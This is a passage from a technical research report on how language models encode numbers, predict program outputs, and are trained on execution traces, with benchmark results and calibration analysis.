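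They also tested whether the waves affect the answers. When a model got a product or quotient wrong, they pushed its activations towards the wave pattern for the correct result, which fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. This is evidence that the waves do affect the answers, but the method isn't a way to repair a model because the experimenter has to know the correct answer already.

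Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Convergent Evolution* that a strong wave doesn't guarantee that a model can use the corresponding remainder. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave with period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a probe could not read the last digit from the LSTM. Its representations of numbers with a given last digit were too spread out to separate from the others.

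The table shows how often simple probes found the right remainder in Fu and colleagues' transformer, which had about 300 million parameters. The percentages are converted from a score that they adjusted for chance.

| Remainder on division by | Probe right | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | 87% | 10% |
| 5 | 71% | 20% |
| 4 | 51% | 25% |
| 3, 7 or 9 | Near chance | 33%, 14% or 11% |

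These figures are minimums. A number's last digit determines its remainder on division by 5, so the 87% for division by 10 means the information for 5 is present at least as often, although the probe for 5 did worse. The failure for 3, 7 and 9 applies only to simple probes of the number tokens' initial activations, and later layers might compute those remainders.

The periods come from the base in which people write numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained networks on sums written in base 15, probes found the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. Charton's networks depended on the base in the same way when they learned common divisors.

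### Probes that predict mistakes

A model's activations can also show that its answer is about to be wrong. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and trained probes on the activations just before the answer. One set of probes predicted the first digit the model would write, and another predicted the correct first digit. In the last layers, both were right more than 90% of the time, although half of the model's answers in the data were wrong.

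The second set of probes might have succeeded by adding the two numbers themselves. To check, Sun and colleagues probed an early layer, where they could read the numbers' digits with 88–100% accuracy. Probes for the correct sum did poorly there and improved only in later layers. The activations therefore seem to contain partial information about the right answer that the model fails to use in its output, as Wen and colleagues also found for carries.

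Comparing the two predictions, or training a single probe to detect errors directly, identified wrong answers with over 90% accuracy. Probes trained on plain sums also worked on the steps of word problems, with over 80% accuracy. When asked to redo the steps a probe had flagged, the model corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones without making any correct ones wrong.

The accuracy of over 90% applies to data in which half of the answers are wrong. If a model gets only 2% of its sums wrong, 84% of the warnings from a probe that is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers will be false alarms. A credence based on such a probe therefore has to account for the base rate of errors.

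### What this predicts for credences

Suppose a model computes the last digit of 36 + 59 with certainty, getting 5, and estimates the sum as 92 with a standard error of 4. With a uniform prior over sums, it should give 77% to 95, 22% to 85 and less than 1% to 105. If the standard error were 2, it should give 99% to 95. The likely wrong answers are therefore off by 10 rather than 1, which fits GPT-J's mistakes.

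Long products are harder. A size estimate helps with the first digit and remainders help with the last, but these codes don't directly give the running sums needed for the middle digits. This fits the digit errors that researchers have observed.

None of these studies tested primality, so the prediction for primes is an inference. The dials with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 together determine only a number's last two digits. For a large number, those digits show only whether 2 or 5 is a factor, and the code for size provides the base rate of primes. A model that used only these quantities should assign the same probability as the reasoner who checks only the last digit, which is 9.3% for a twelve-digit number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

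The code identifies a number below 100 completely, so a model can memorise which ones are prime. With a longer number, the model has to combine several tokens. In a small Llama model, Štefánik and colleagues could recover the second-to-last token of a number from the representation of its last token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, such as twelve-digit numbers, which have four. The model can still use attention to read the earlier tokens, so this makes checks for larger factors harder but doesn't rule them out.

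A model could also have learned to compute remainders for 3 or 7 in its later layers. To test this, an experimenter can ask an open model whether numbers are prime and train probes for these remainders at every layer. If a probe for 3 succeeds, patching can show whether the model uses the remainder. The experimenter would choose a multiple of 3 that isn't divisible by 2, 5 or 7. In the model's activations for that number, they would replace only the part that encodes the remainder, using the same part from a number that leaves a remainder of 1. If the model checks divisibility by 3, it should then give "Yes" a higher probability.

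## Predicting what a program outputs without running it

A sum or a product is a very simple program. Longer programs add conditions and loops, so each step can depend on the result of the one before. A reader can still often rule out most outputs from the program's text without following the steps, and the target probabilities for a reasoner with limited computation have to be spread over the outputs that remain.

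### A target for a ten-step program

The Python function below goes through a string of letters and keeps a count. It adds 3 for every "a", and for every other letter it subtracts 3 unless the count is already 0.

```
def f(s):
    n = 0
    for c in s:
        if c == "a":
            n = n + 3
        elif n > 0:
            n = n - 3
    return n
```

Suppose an experimenter draws ten letters at random, each equally likely to be "a" or "b", and gets "bbaabbabaa". The count starts at 0, moves in steps of 3, never drops below 0 and can rise at most ten times, so the output must be a multiple of 3 from 0 to 30. Programmers use the word "invariant" for a fact that holds throughout a run, such as "n is a multiple of 3". A reasoner who knows only that the output is one of eleven multiples of 3 should give each a probability of 9.1%.

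The eleven outputs differ in frequency. Of the 1,024 possible strings, 252 give 0 and only one gives 30. A person or model that has seen the function run on many random strings can use these frequencies as base rates. Counting the letters also helps, because strings with few "a"s give low outputs and this string has five of each letter. The string ends in two "a"s, so the output must be at least 6.

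| Output | Range and invariant | Base rates | Letter counts | Letter counts and last two letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 24.6% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 20.5% | 35.7% | 0% |
| 6 | 9.1% | 20.5% | 29.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 11.7% | 13.9% | 35.7% |
| 12 | 9.1% | 11.7% | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| 15 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 18 to 30 together | 45.5% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Log loss if the output is 6 | 2.40 | 1.58 | 1.21 | 0.69 |

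Following all ten steps gives counts of 0, 0, 3, 6, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3 and 6, so the output is 6. Assuming that the five "a"s and five "b"s cancel out gives 0, which is correct for only one in six strings with five of each letter.

Many programs can return text or lists of any length. A reasoner can't spread probability evenly over infinitely many outputs, so it has to concentrate it on the likelier ones and keep some for everything else, including an error message.

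### Whether a program stops

Some programs run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "runs forever". Given its own text, D therefore halts exactly when H outputs "runs forever", so H is wrong about D.

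The proof rules out a method that works for every program, but for many programs it is easy to tell whether they stop. The function above stops when it reaches the end of the string. A program with no outside input will repeat forever if it returns to an earlier state, with every variable as it was and the same line next.

When no such argument applies, running the program can confirm that it halts but can't confirm that it never will. A reasoner can still update on the time that has passed. Suppose two-thirds of the programs in a collection halt, and nine in ten of those do so within a million steps. For a program still running after a million steps, the credence that it will halt should fall from 67% to

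(2/3 × 1/10) / (2/3 × 1/10 + 1/3) = 1/6, or 17%.

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for software that checks other software. A program counted as terminating only if it halted for every possible input, which 65.6% did. A correct "terminates" earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 32. A correct "doesn't terminate" earned 1 point if the model also gave a valid description of an endless run, and a wrong one lost 16. Answering "unknown" scored 0.

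Under these rules, answering "terminates" gains points on average only if the credence that the program terminates is above 32/34, or 94%. Someone who knew only the base rate should answer "unknown" every time, because always answering "terminates" would lose an average of 9.7 points per program.

Sultan and colleagues therefore also sampled ten answers per program and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. With this rule, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both using traced reasoning, outscored all but one of the competition's specialised tools. The rule helped weaker models much more. Qwen3-32B went from a score of 225 to 2,895, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, went from −5,145 to 546.

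GPT-5's answers conflicted for only 3% of programs, and Sultan and colleagues interpret its small gain from voting as a sign of good calibration. However, agreement measures only consistency, and a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would show just as much of it. GPT-5's single answers were nearly always right, which is better evidence of good calibration. But when it correctly answered that a program doesn't terminate, its proof, a description of the endless run, was valid only 41% of the time.

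Smaller models also do well on easier programs. *CWM* (2025) introduces an open model that Meta trained on execution traces. The paper reports that this model and Qwen3 each judged about 94% of a set of Python programs correctly when they reasoned before answering.

### CRUXEval and what became of it

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual format for testing output prediction. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input, and the model has to give the exact output. A second task asks for an input that produces a given output.

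The language model Code Llama 34B wrote the functions. Gu and colleagues gave it the names of 69 standard operations on text, lists and dictionaries, and collected 102,000 functions with 489,306 pairs of inputs and outputs. They kept only functions that a good programmer could work through in about a minute without taking notes. The code had to be 75 to 300 characters long, give the same output every time, finish within two seconds and raise no errors. They also excluded decimals and most arithmetic with larger numbers, then drew 800 of the remaining functions at random.

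GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and about 82% when it wrote out its steps first. But for GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, Gu and colleagues found many functions that a model got right when it answered directly and wrong when it wrote out steps.

Even when it wrote out its steps, GPT-4 failed all ten attempts on 54 functions. An experimenter who measured its credence by counting samples would find almost no credence in the correct outputs. One of these functions uses an instruction that removes a prefix from a text, but passes the text and the prefix in the wrong order, so the text stays unchanged. GPT-4 removed the prefix anyway, as the variable names suggested.

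Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, found that two of the best models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each answered about 99% of the benchmark's questions correctly. The researchers then changed one part of the questions at a time, by giving a function new inputs, renaming its variables, restructuring its code without changing what it does, or rewording the instructions.

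| Questions | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 99.1% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| New inputs | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Renamed variables | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| Restructured code | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Reworded instructions | 76.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |

GPT-5.2 dropped from 99% to between 76% and 80% whichever part of the question changed, even when only the instructions were new. This suggests that its 99% depended on having seen the published questions, and that about 76% is closer to its real ability under these conditions. Spiess and colleagues used each service's default settings, so the models may not have reasoned for equally long, which could also explain why GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, did better than GPT-5.2 on changed questions.

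Some of the new inputs made functions fail. With the original instructions, GPT-5.2 identified the correct error in only 15% of 834 such cases, but in 81% once the instructions mentioned errors and gave an example. The low figure is partly defensible, because the original instructions were to give an output value and none of the published questions ends in an error. A reasoner who relied on that base rate would think errors very unlikely. Endless loops caused 36 of the failures. With the original instructions, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 64% of these and GPT-5.2 recognised none.

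### Longer runs of real programs

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a harder benchmark with 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most are solutions to programming contests, and the rest are textbook algorithms and one routine from a software library. Each case has four questions. Two ask for the program's final output, one for an input that leads to a short run and one for an input that leads to a longer run. The other two ask for the values of several variables in the longer run, at a set point inside a loop and just after the loop ends.

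The models had no tools and answered each question in a new session. The table shows the share of completed answers that were correct for three of the four models, once with reasoning set to high and once with it off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" was the provider's minimal setting.

| Model and reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
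| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen3.8-27B's direct answers were no worse on long runs than on short ones, as one would expect if most of its correct answers were outputs that a reader can guess from the text. Guessing rarely works for the values of several variables at once, and the model never got these right when it answered directly.

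Across all models and settings, switching to the longer run turned 528 correct answers for Python programs into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.9 percentage points. But the inputs also differed in other ways, such as the size of the numbers and the length of the answer. When Chen and colleagues compared questions of the same type and controlled for the model and the size of the program's stored data, doubling the number of steps had no clear effect. It multiplied the odds of an error by 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.11.

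One of their examples shows how a long run can be easy. The program reads a string of 0s and 1s and adds something to a total at each character. For the long input, "01" repeated 501 times, the loop runs 1,002 times. Working through the first eight iterations shows that the odd-numbered ones add 0, 2, 4 and 6, while the even-numbered ones add 2 each time. If the pattern continues, the total is

(0 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,000) + 501 × 2 = 250,500 + 1,002 = 251,502,

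which is the correct output. A reasoner who notices such a cheap pattern can be nearly certain after eight steps. The library routine, which looks for the cheapest way to send goods through a network, was at the other extreme. The best model answered only 6 of its 120 questions correctly.

### What one pass can compute

Complexity theory partly explains the gap between direct answers and traced reasoning. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute anything a given transformer can compute in one pass. A threshold circuit is made of gates that each output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. Fixed depth means the number of layers of gates doesn't grow with the length of the input. The proof assumes the transformer stores its numbers with limited precision.

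Such circuits can still add and multiply long numbers, among other things. They can also compute f, although its output depends on every letter. Let the balance be the number of "a"s minus the number of "b"s so far, starting from 0. The output is 3 times the difference between the final balance and the lowest one. For "bbaabbabaa", the final balance is 0 and the lowest is −2, so the output is 3 × 2 = 6. A circuit can compute all the balances at the same time instead of one after another.

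Other programs appear to have no such shortcut. Suppose a program has five variables with different values, and each line rearranges those values. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that finding the final arrangement is as hard as any problem that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Complexity theorists have conjectured that threshold circuits of fixed depth can't solve all of these problems. If so, no single transformer can find the final arrangement in one pass for programs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem itself doesn't depend on this conjecture.

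Writing out steps removes the obstacle, because the model can write the new arrangement after each line and handle one line per pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states if it writes a number of steps proportional to the input's length. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

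These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't prevent a network with a hundred layers from following a ten-step loop in a direct answer. They also don't show that training will produce the right procedure. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's ability to reason without writing out steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

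### How errors grow with length

Each written step is also a chance to make a mistake. If steps failed independently, accuracy would follow the same formula as for close carries in addition, (1 − p)ⁿ. In two recent papers, accuracy on long, repetitive tasks stayed close to 100% for longer than this formula predicts and then fell faster.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain this by small errors in attention that add up over the text. They treat the total error as having q separate parts, each drawn from a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the length c of the task. The answer is wrong once the total passes a threshold. A second parameter, r, measures the noise relative to that threshold. With q = 2, their formula reduces to

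accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

In January 2026 they tested the general formula on about 200,000 prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks included list reversal and a loop that repeatedly multiplies a number and adds to it. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely on one task.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Focused Are LLMs?*, had described the fall two months earlier as an "accuracy cliff". They gave GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini models tasks such as adding long numbers or replacing each letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet. Their formula for an output of N tokens is

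accuracy = e^(−β₀ × α^(N−1) × N),

where β₀ is the basic error rate per token and each additional token multiplies that rate by α. If α is 1, the errors are independent. In their results, the cliff typically came at lengths between about 10 and 100.

The table compares the three curves. Their parameters were chosen for this report so that all three give 63.2% at a length of 100 and the last two also agree at a length of 50.

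| Length | Independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli (q = 2) | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 40.0% | 22.1% | Practically 0% |
| 400 | 16.0% | 6.1% | Practically 0% |

Both accounts hold that errors in different parts of an answer are connected, and both attribute this to attention. The evidence is the shape of the accuracy curves, not measurements inside the networks. For very long tasks, one account predicts a gradual decline and the other predicts almost certain failure. Bie and colleagues found that carry errors are nearly independent when models add numbers, which conflicts with both accounts.

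A model that has written out a long run should therefore give its answer a lower probability than its accuracy on short runs suggests. Splitting the task into shorter pieces may help. Hou and colleagues show that, under their formula, prompting separately for each piece is more accurate once a task is long enough. With the parameters in the table, a model would get four separate pieces of length 50 all right 0.982⁴ = 93% of the time, ignoring any mistakes in splitting and joining them.

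### Misleading names and confidence

Language models can become less accurate at predicting a program's output when its variables are renamed, even though the output stays the same. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the direct answers of 17 models from 2024 and early 2025. Replacing the names in CRUXEval functions with generic ones lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The drop was 8.2 points on programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest solutions with more informative names. False comments lowered accuracy more, by 12.0 and 16.0 points respectively.

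Names may also help a model recall an output it has seen. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave models familiar LiveCodeBench programs with new inputs. GPT-4o returned the output for the old input 13 times with the original names and twice with misleading ones. Misleading names sometimes hurt accuracy less than names that look almost alike, such as long rows of similar characters. GPT-4o got 82.9% of LiveCodeBench questions right with the original names, 82.3% with misleading names and 68.7% with look-alike names. Telling the variables apart was apparently harder for it than ignoring their meaning.

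In ordinary code, a function called "compute_max" usually returns a maximum, so a reasoner without time to follow the steps can reasonably rely on the name. The name becomes a surface cue only when it was chosen at random or to mislead by the experimenter, who should disclose this in the prompt.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) also measured confidence, in open models with up to 8 billion parameters. When misleading names changed the apparent meaning only slightly, accuracy rose with confidence across the middle range, from about 38% to 42%. When the names were more misleading, accuracy peaked at about 55% at fairly low confidence and fell to about 33% at higher confidence. At the highest confidence, accuracy collapsed in both cases, probably because models had got stuck repeating the same text with near certainty.

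With misleading names, the models' confidence in their wrong answers rose on 24 of the 50 problems and fell on 26, so the names did not consistently make them more confident in their mistakes. Confidence here means the average log probability of all the tokens in a response, compared with the same model's other responses, so it depends on how predictable the wording is as well as how sure the model is of the output. Researchers can use it to test whether more confident answers are more often right, but not whether the model is calibrated.

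An experimenter can use the function f to test calibration directly. They can draw several hundred strings of ten letters, tell the model how the strings were drawn, and ask for the probability of each of the eleven outputs in separate sessions with reasoning off. Comparing the answers with the columns of the first table would show which patterns the model uses. If the model assigns some probability to 7, it has missed the invariant. If it assigns most of the probability to 0 whenever the string has five of each letter, it is assuming that the two letters cancel out.

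The experimenter can then state that the names are arbitrary and rename n to "always_zero". The targets stay the same, so a rise in the model's credence for 0 would measure the effect of the name. With reasoning on, the experimenter can lengthen the strings to 50, 100 and 200 letters, and the model's stated confidence in its final answer should fall along with its accuracy.

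## Training models on step-by-step records of program runs

An execution trace records the values of a program's variables after each step of a run, which source code seldom shows. Since 2021, researchers have trained language models on these traces. The training makes models much better at predicting a program's output when they write out the steps. It is less clear whether it also improves the answers they give without writing out the steps, or the probabilities they assign to those answers.

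### A trace of a five-line program

The function below sets y to x, replaces y with 2y + 1 three times, and returns the last digit of the result.

```
def f(x):
    y = x
    for i in range(3):
        y = 2 * y + 1
    return y % 10
```

To make training data, an experimenter runs the function with software that pauses after every line and saves the variables. The table shows the record for x = 4 in two formats. The full trace repeats every variable, and the compact trace lists only those that changed.

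| Line just run | Full trace | Compact trace |
|---|---|---|
| y = x | x = 4, y = 4 | y = 4 |
| for | x = 4, y = 4, i = 0 | i = 0 |
| y = 2 * y + 1 | x = 4, y = 9, i = 0 | y = 9 |
| for | x = 4, y = 9, i = 1 | i = 1 |
| y = 2 * y + 1 | x = 4, y = 19, i = 1 | y = 19 |
| for | x = 4, y = 19, i = 2 | i = 2 |
| y = 2 * y + 1 | x = 4, y = 39, i = 2 | y = 39 |
| for (no passes left) | x = 4, y = 39, i = 2 | no change |
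| return | returns 9 | returns 9 |

The model trains on the program followed by its trace. Given the code and the state x = 4, y = 9, i = 1, for example, it has to predict that y becomes 19. A program world model is a model that has learned to predict how a program's state changes when the next line runs. It can simulate a whole run by writing one state after another.

A reasoner who doesn't trace the run can still notice that 2y + 1 is always odd, and should give a probability of 20% to each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

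### From direct answers to scratchpads

In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained an LSTM to read short artificial programs one character at a time and write their outputs without intermediate steps. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues had transformers write the variables after each line of a Python function before giving its output. They called this intermediate text a scratchpad, and using it worked better than predicting the output directly. Their models could read only 512 tokens, which ruled out long runs. In 2024 Ansong Ni and colleagues introduced the compact format and put traces in the prompt to help a model repair faulty programs.

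*What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, by Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), compares the formats on Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 300,000 Python functions, generated inputs with a language model and by random variation, and recorded over 1.5 million runs.

They also introduced a third format, the dynamic scratchpad. The model sees only the program and the current state, and writes the next state, which then replaces the current one. The state must therefore include a count of how far each loop has got. In a loop over the letters of "aba", the current letter alone wouldn't show which "a" the program had reached.

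The table gives their results on CRUXEval, the benchmark of short Python functions. The average number of steps covers only the outputs the model got right.

| Training | Correct outputs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 37.8% | – |
| Direct answers | 49.3% | 1 |
| Full traces | 78.7% | 10.8 lines |
| Compact traces | 79.7% | 11.8 lines |
| Dynamic scratchpad, one line at a time | 73.3% | 8.3 lines |
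| Dynamic scratchpad, 1 to 10 lines at a time | 60.8% | 2.9 lines |

The compact format beat the full one by eight functions out of 800, which could easily be chance. A correct output also doesn't guarantee a correct trace. In the full format, the entire trace was correct for only 75.5% of functions, so about one in 25 correct outputs followed a trace that contained a mistake.

Most of the errors involved strings. Models often picked the wrong character from a string, because tokens don't line up with characters. This happened most with the dynamic scratchpad, where the model had to count from the start of the string at every step. The other formats showed which character came last. Models also misjudged built-in operations such as "istitle", which checks whether a text is capitalised like a title. Recording smaller steps doesn't help with these operations, because each is a single step.

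The formats differed more in accuracy on longer runs. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues chose just under 100 functions with nested loops, whose runs were about seven times as long. Outputs were correct 77.4% of the time with compact traces, 73.1% with the one-line dynamic scratchpad, 64.5% with full traces and 47.3% with direct answers.

On a binary counter, the dynamic scratchpad got eight of nine outputs right, compared with five for compact traces and four for full ones. One of its runs required 14,055 correct predictions in a row. If errors were independent, a model would need an error rate below 0.005% per step to have a 50% chance of doing this. On CRUXEval, the same format got 3.7% of single steps wrong, so accuracy can depend far more on the kind of step than on the number of steps.

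### Meta's Code World Model

*CWM* describes a much larger effort to train a model with 32 billion parameters. Meta's researchers traced more than 120 million Python functions, as well as solutions to programming contests and the tests of over 21,000 software projects. They had another model rewrite some of the traces in ordinary English, which gave 75 million further examples. They also recorded three million sessions in which AI agents worked on software, including the agents' commands and the computer's responses.

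The model first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code. In the next stage, called mid-training, it trained on 5 trillion tokens, 30% of them from the traces and agent sessions. It then trained on 100 billion tokens of example replies and worked documents. The final stage was reinforcement learning on contest problems, mathematics and software repair.

To find out what each kind of data contributed, the researchers trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters. They trained all of them on the same 6 trillion tokens, then on different mixtures of data for another trillion. SWE-bench Verified, the second test in the table, asks a model to fix 500 real faults in existing software. The researchers ran this test after training the models further on example replies.

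| Data added in mid-training | CRUXEval output prediction | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Proposed code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on traces raised the output prediction score by 29 points but hardly changed the software repair score. The two repair scores, 18.6% and 18.4%, differ by one problem out of 500. Each has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so this test alone could have missed a gain of a few points. But the researchers also measured log loss, which is more sensitive. Adding traces changed the loss on correct repairs from 0.55 to 0.54, and the loss on records of agents attempting repairs from 0.37 to 0.38. Training on agent sessions lowered the loss on those records to 0.29.

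The split is probably because software repair rarely requires simulation. The agent can run the program, and its harder tasks are finding the faulty code in a large project and deciding what to change. Chen and colleagues, who built the benchmark of longer program runs, cite this result as a reason to measure execution prediction separately from agents' overall performance. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also found little benefit for writing code. When they added traces to a training mixture, the score on a standard programming test went from 56.7% to between 53.7% and 58.5%, depending on the trace format.

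Simulation helps more when the model uses it for a task, such as choosing among its own solutions. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models on traces written in ordinary English. This raised CRUXEval scores from 37.5% to 68.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 75.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. After reinforcement learning on both writing programs and predicting outputs, the models wrote several solutions to each contest problem and simulated them on the example tests. Submitting the solution that passed the most simulated tests improved results by up to 5.5 points. Actually running the tests worked slightly better, so the method is most useful when running code is slow or impossible.

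### Where written traces go wrong

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined the mistakes made by Meta's model. On CRUXEval, 46% of outputs were strings, but strings accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. To separate the effect of data type from that of program structure, Rahmani tested chains of simple functions, each applied to the previous result. With numbers, lists and other non-string data, the model got all 70 chains of five functions right. With strings, accuracy was 75% for chains of two and 25% for chains of five, although the model got the individual functions right 95.3% of the time. If errors were independent, that rate would give 79% accuracy on chains of five.

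Rahmani attributes the errors to tokenization. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't appear when "a-.-.b" is tokenized, so the model can't find the separator by matching tokens. Each operation can also change how the whole string is split into tokens, which would explain why errors build up faster than they would if they were independent. This is a hypothesis, since Rahmani didn't train a model with different tokens.

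Long runs failed for another reason. Rahmani used programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of a few variables, and the model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. The model usually updated the variables correctly but wrote the wrong next line of the program. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model was right 90% of the time after 128 steps, which corresponds to an error in about 0.08% of steps. Copying the next line requires the model to keep its place in the text, so the result fits the accounts in which attention causes long-run errors.

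### Answers that skip the steps

A model could learn to write accurate traces without getting better at giving the output immediately. The table lists CRUXEval results that bear on this, with two results for written steps at the bottom for comparison. In the Llama rows, the added data made up 10% of a training mixture of code.

| Model | Form of answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary code training | Direct | 36.4% |
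| With compact traces added | Direct | 38.8% |
| With direct answers added | Direct | 41.8% |
| Meta's model | Direct, in ordinary text | 66.6% |
| Meta's model | Jump to the return value, in trace format | 58.1% |
| Meta's model, trained further on jumps | Jump to the return value | 77.9% |
| Meta's model | Full trace | 87.7% |
| Meta's model | Reasoning in ordinary text | 94.3% |

Training Llama on traces improved its direct answers by 2.4 points, less than half the gain from training on direct answers. There may have been too few traces to help more, since they were a small part of a short training run.

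The ablation of Meta's model seems to show a much larger effect, but its 73.9% may not measure direct answers. Other results in the same paper, described as "without any reasoning", give the full model 83.4% on CRUXEval, well above the 66.6% for direct answers. They also give it 93.3% on school mathematics problems, which is hard to believe unless the model wrote out some steps. If the ablation used a similar set-up, part of the gain from traces came from the model writing better intermediate steps.

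The clearest evidence comes from *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026). A debugger lets programmers pause a program at a chosen line. Beck and colleagues removed states from Meta's traces, so the model had to predict the state at a later line, or the return value, without writing the states in between. After 50 billion tokens of this training, the model's accuracy on jumps to the return value rose from 58.1% to 77.9%, which is 11 points higher than its accuracy when answering directly in ordinary text. It reached 83.2% when the prompt named the line to jump to, but in that format it also writes out the function's other variables, so 77.9% better measures direct answers.

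Beck and colleagues trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on traces alone, and it got 48.0% of jumps to the return value right. For both models, accuracy fell as a jump covered more of the run, and it fell faster for the smaller one. The models nearly always predicted the right line for the program to reach, and most mistakes were in the values of the variables.

These gains may come from the model carrying out several steps inside its layers, or from it having learned patterns that make the steps unnecessary. In the five-line program, three passes turn x into 8x + 7, so a model that knows this pattern can get the last digit of 39 without first working out 9 or 19. A logical inductor similarly learns to predict a slow program's outputs before the runs finish. Beck and colleagues' results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

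Skipping steps is harder when the steps have no pattern. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, trained a small transformer on programs that shuffle five variables, a task that appears to have no shortcut. The transformer learned to follow complete reshuffles only when the training text revealed some of the values after every command. A linear recurrent network, which carries a running summary from token to token, learned the task with several commands between reveals and handled longer programs than it had trained on.

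### Whether the confidence improves too

Siems and colleagues point out that a model skipping a loop has to keep a probability distribution over the states the program might be in, which later lines can narrow down. Suppose a model skips the loop in the five-line program and gives each odd digit a probability of 20%. If a later line shows that the output is above 4, the probabilities of 1 and 3 drop to 0 and those of 5, 7 and 9 rise to 33.3% each.

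Armengol-Estapé and colleagues come closest to testing whether trained models assign suitable probabilities. They trained one version of the dynamic scratchpad to predict the program's state 1 to 10 lines ahead. Both its accuracy and the probability it assigned to its predictions fell as it predicted further ahead. They describe this as calibration, but the trend shows only that confidence fell along with accuracy. An overconfident model whose accuracy dropped from 90% to 50% while its confidence dropped from 99% to 95% would show the same trend.

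Beck and colleagues also used the model's confidence to set the length of each jump, and the results were poor. On the functions with nested loops, this method got 43.0% of outputs right, fewer than the model trained on direct answers. On the binary counter, it got one of nine outputs right. A search that used the correct states to choose among the same model's predictions got all nine, so the model could make the right jumps, but its confidence didn't show which ones were right. They leave open whether a model's uncertainty can be used to decide when to jump.

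How a model trains on traces should affect its confidence. When a model can't fully compute a jump, ordinary training rewards it for matching the frequencies of the outputs that remain possible, such as 20% for each odd digit when it knows only that the digit is odd. Training one line at a time gives little practice at this, because a simple calculation usually determines the next state. Maimon and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct output and −1 for a wrong one. This rewards always naming the most likely output, even when its probability is low, and may make a model overconfident.

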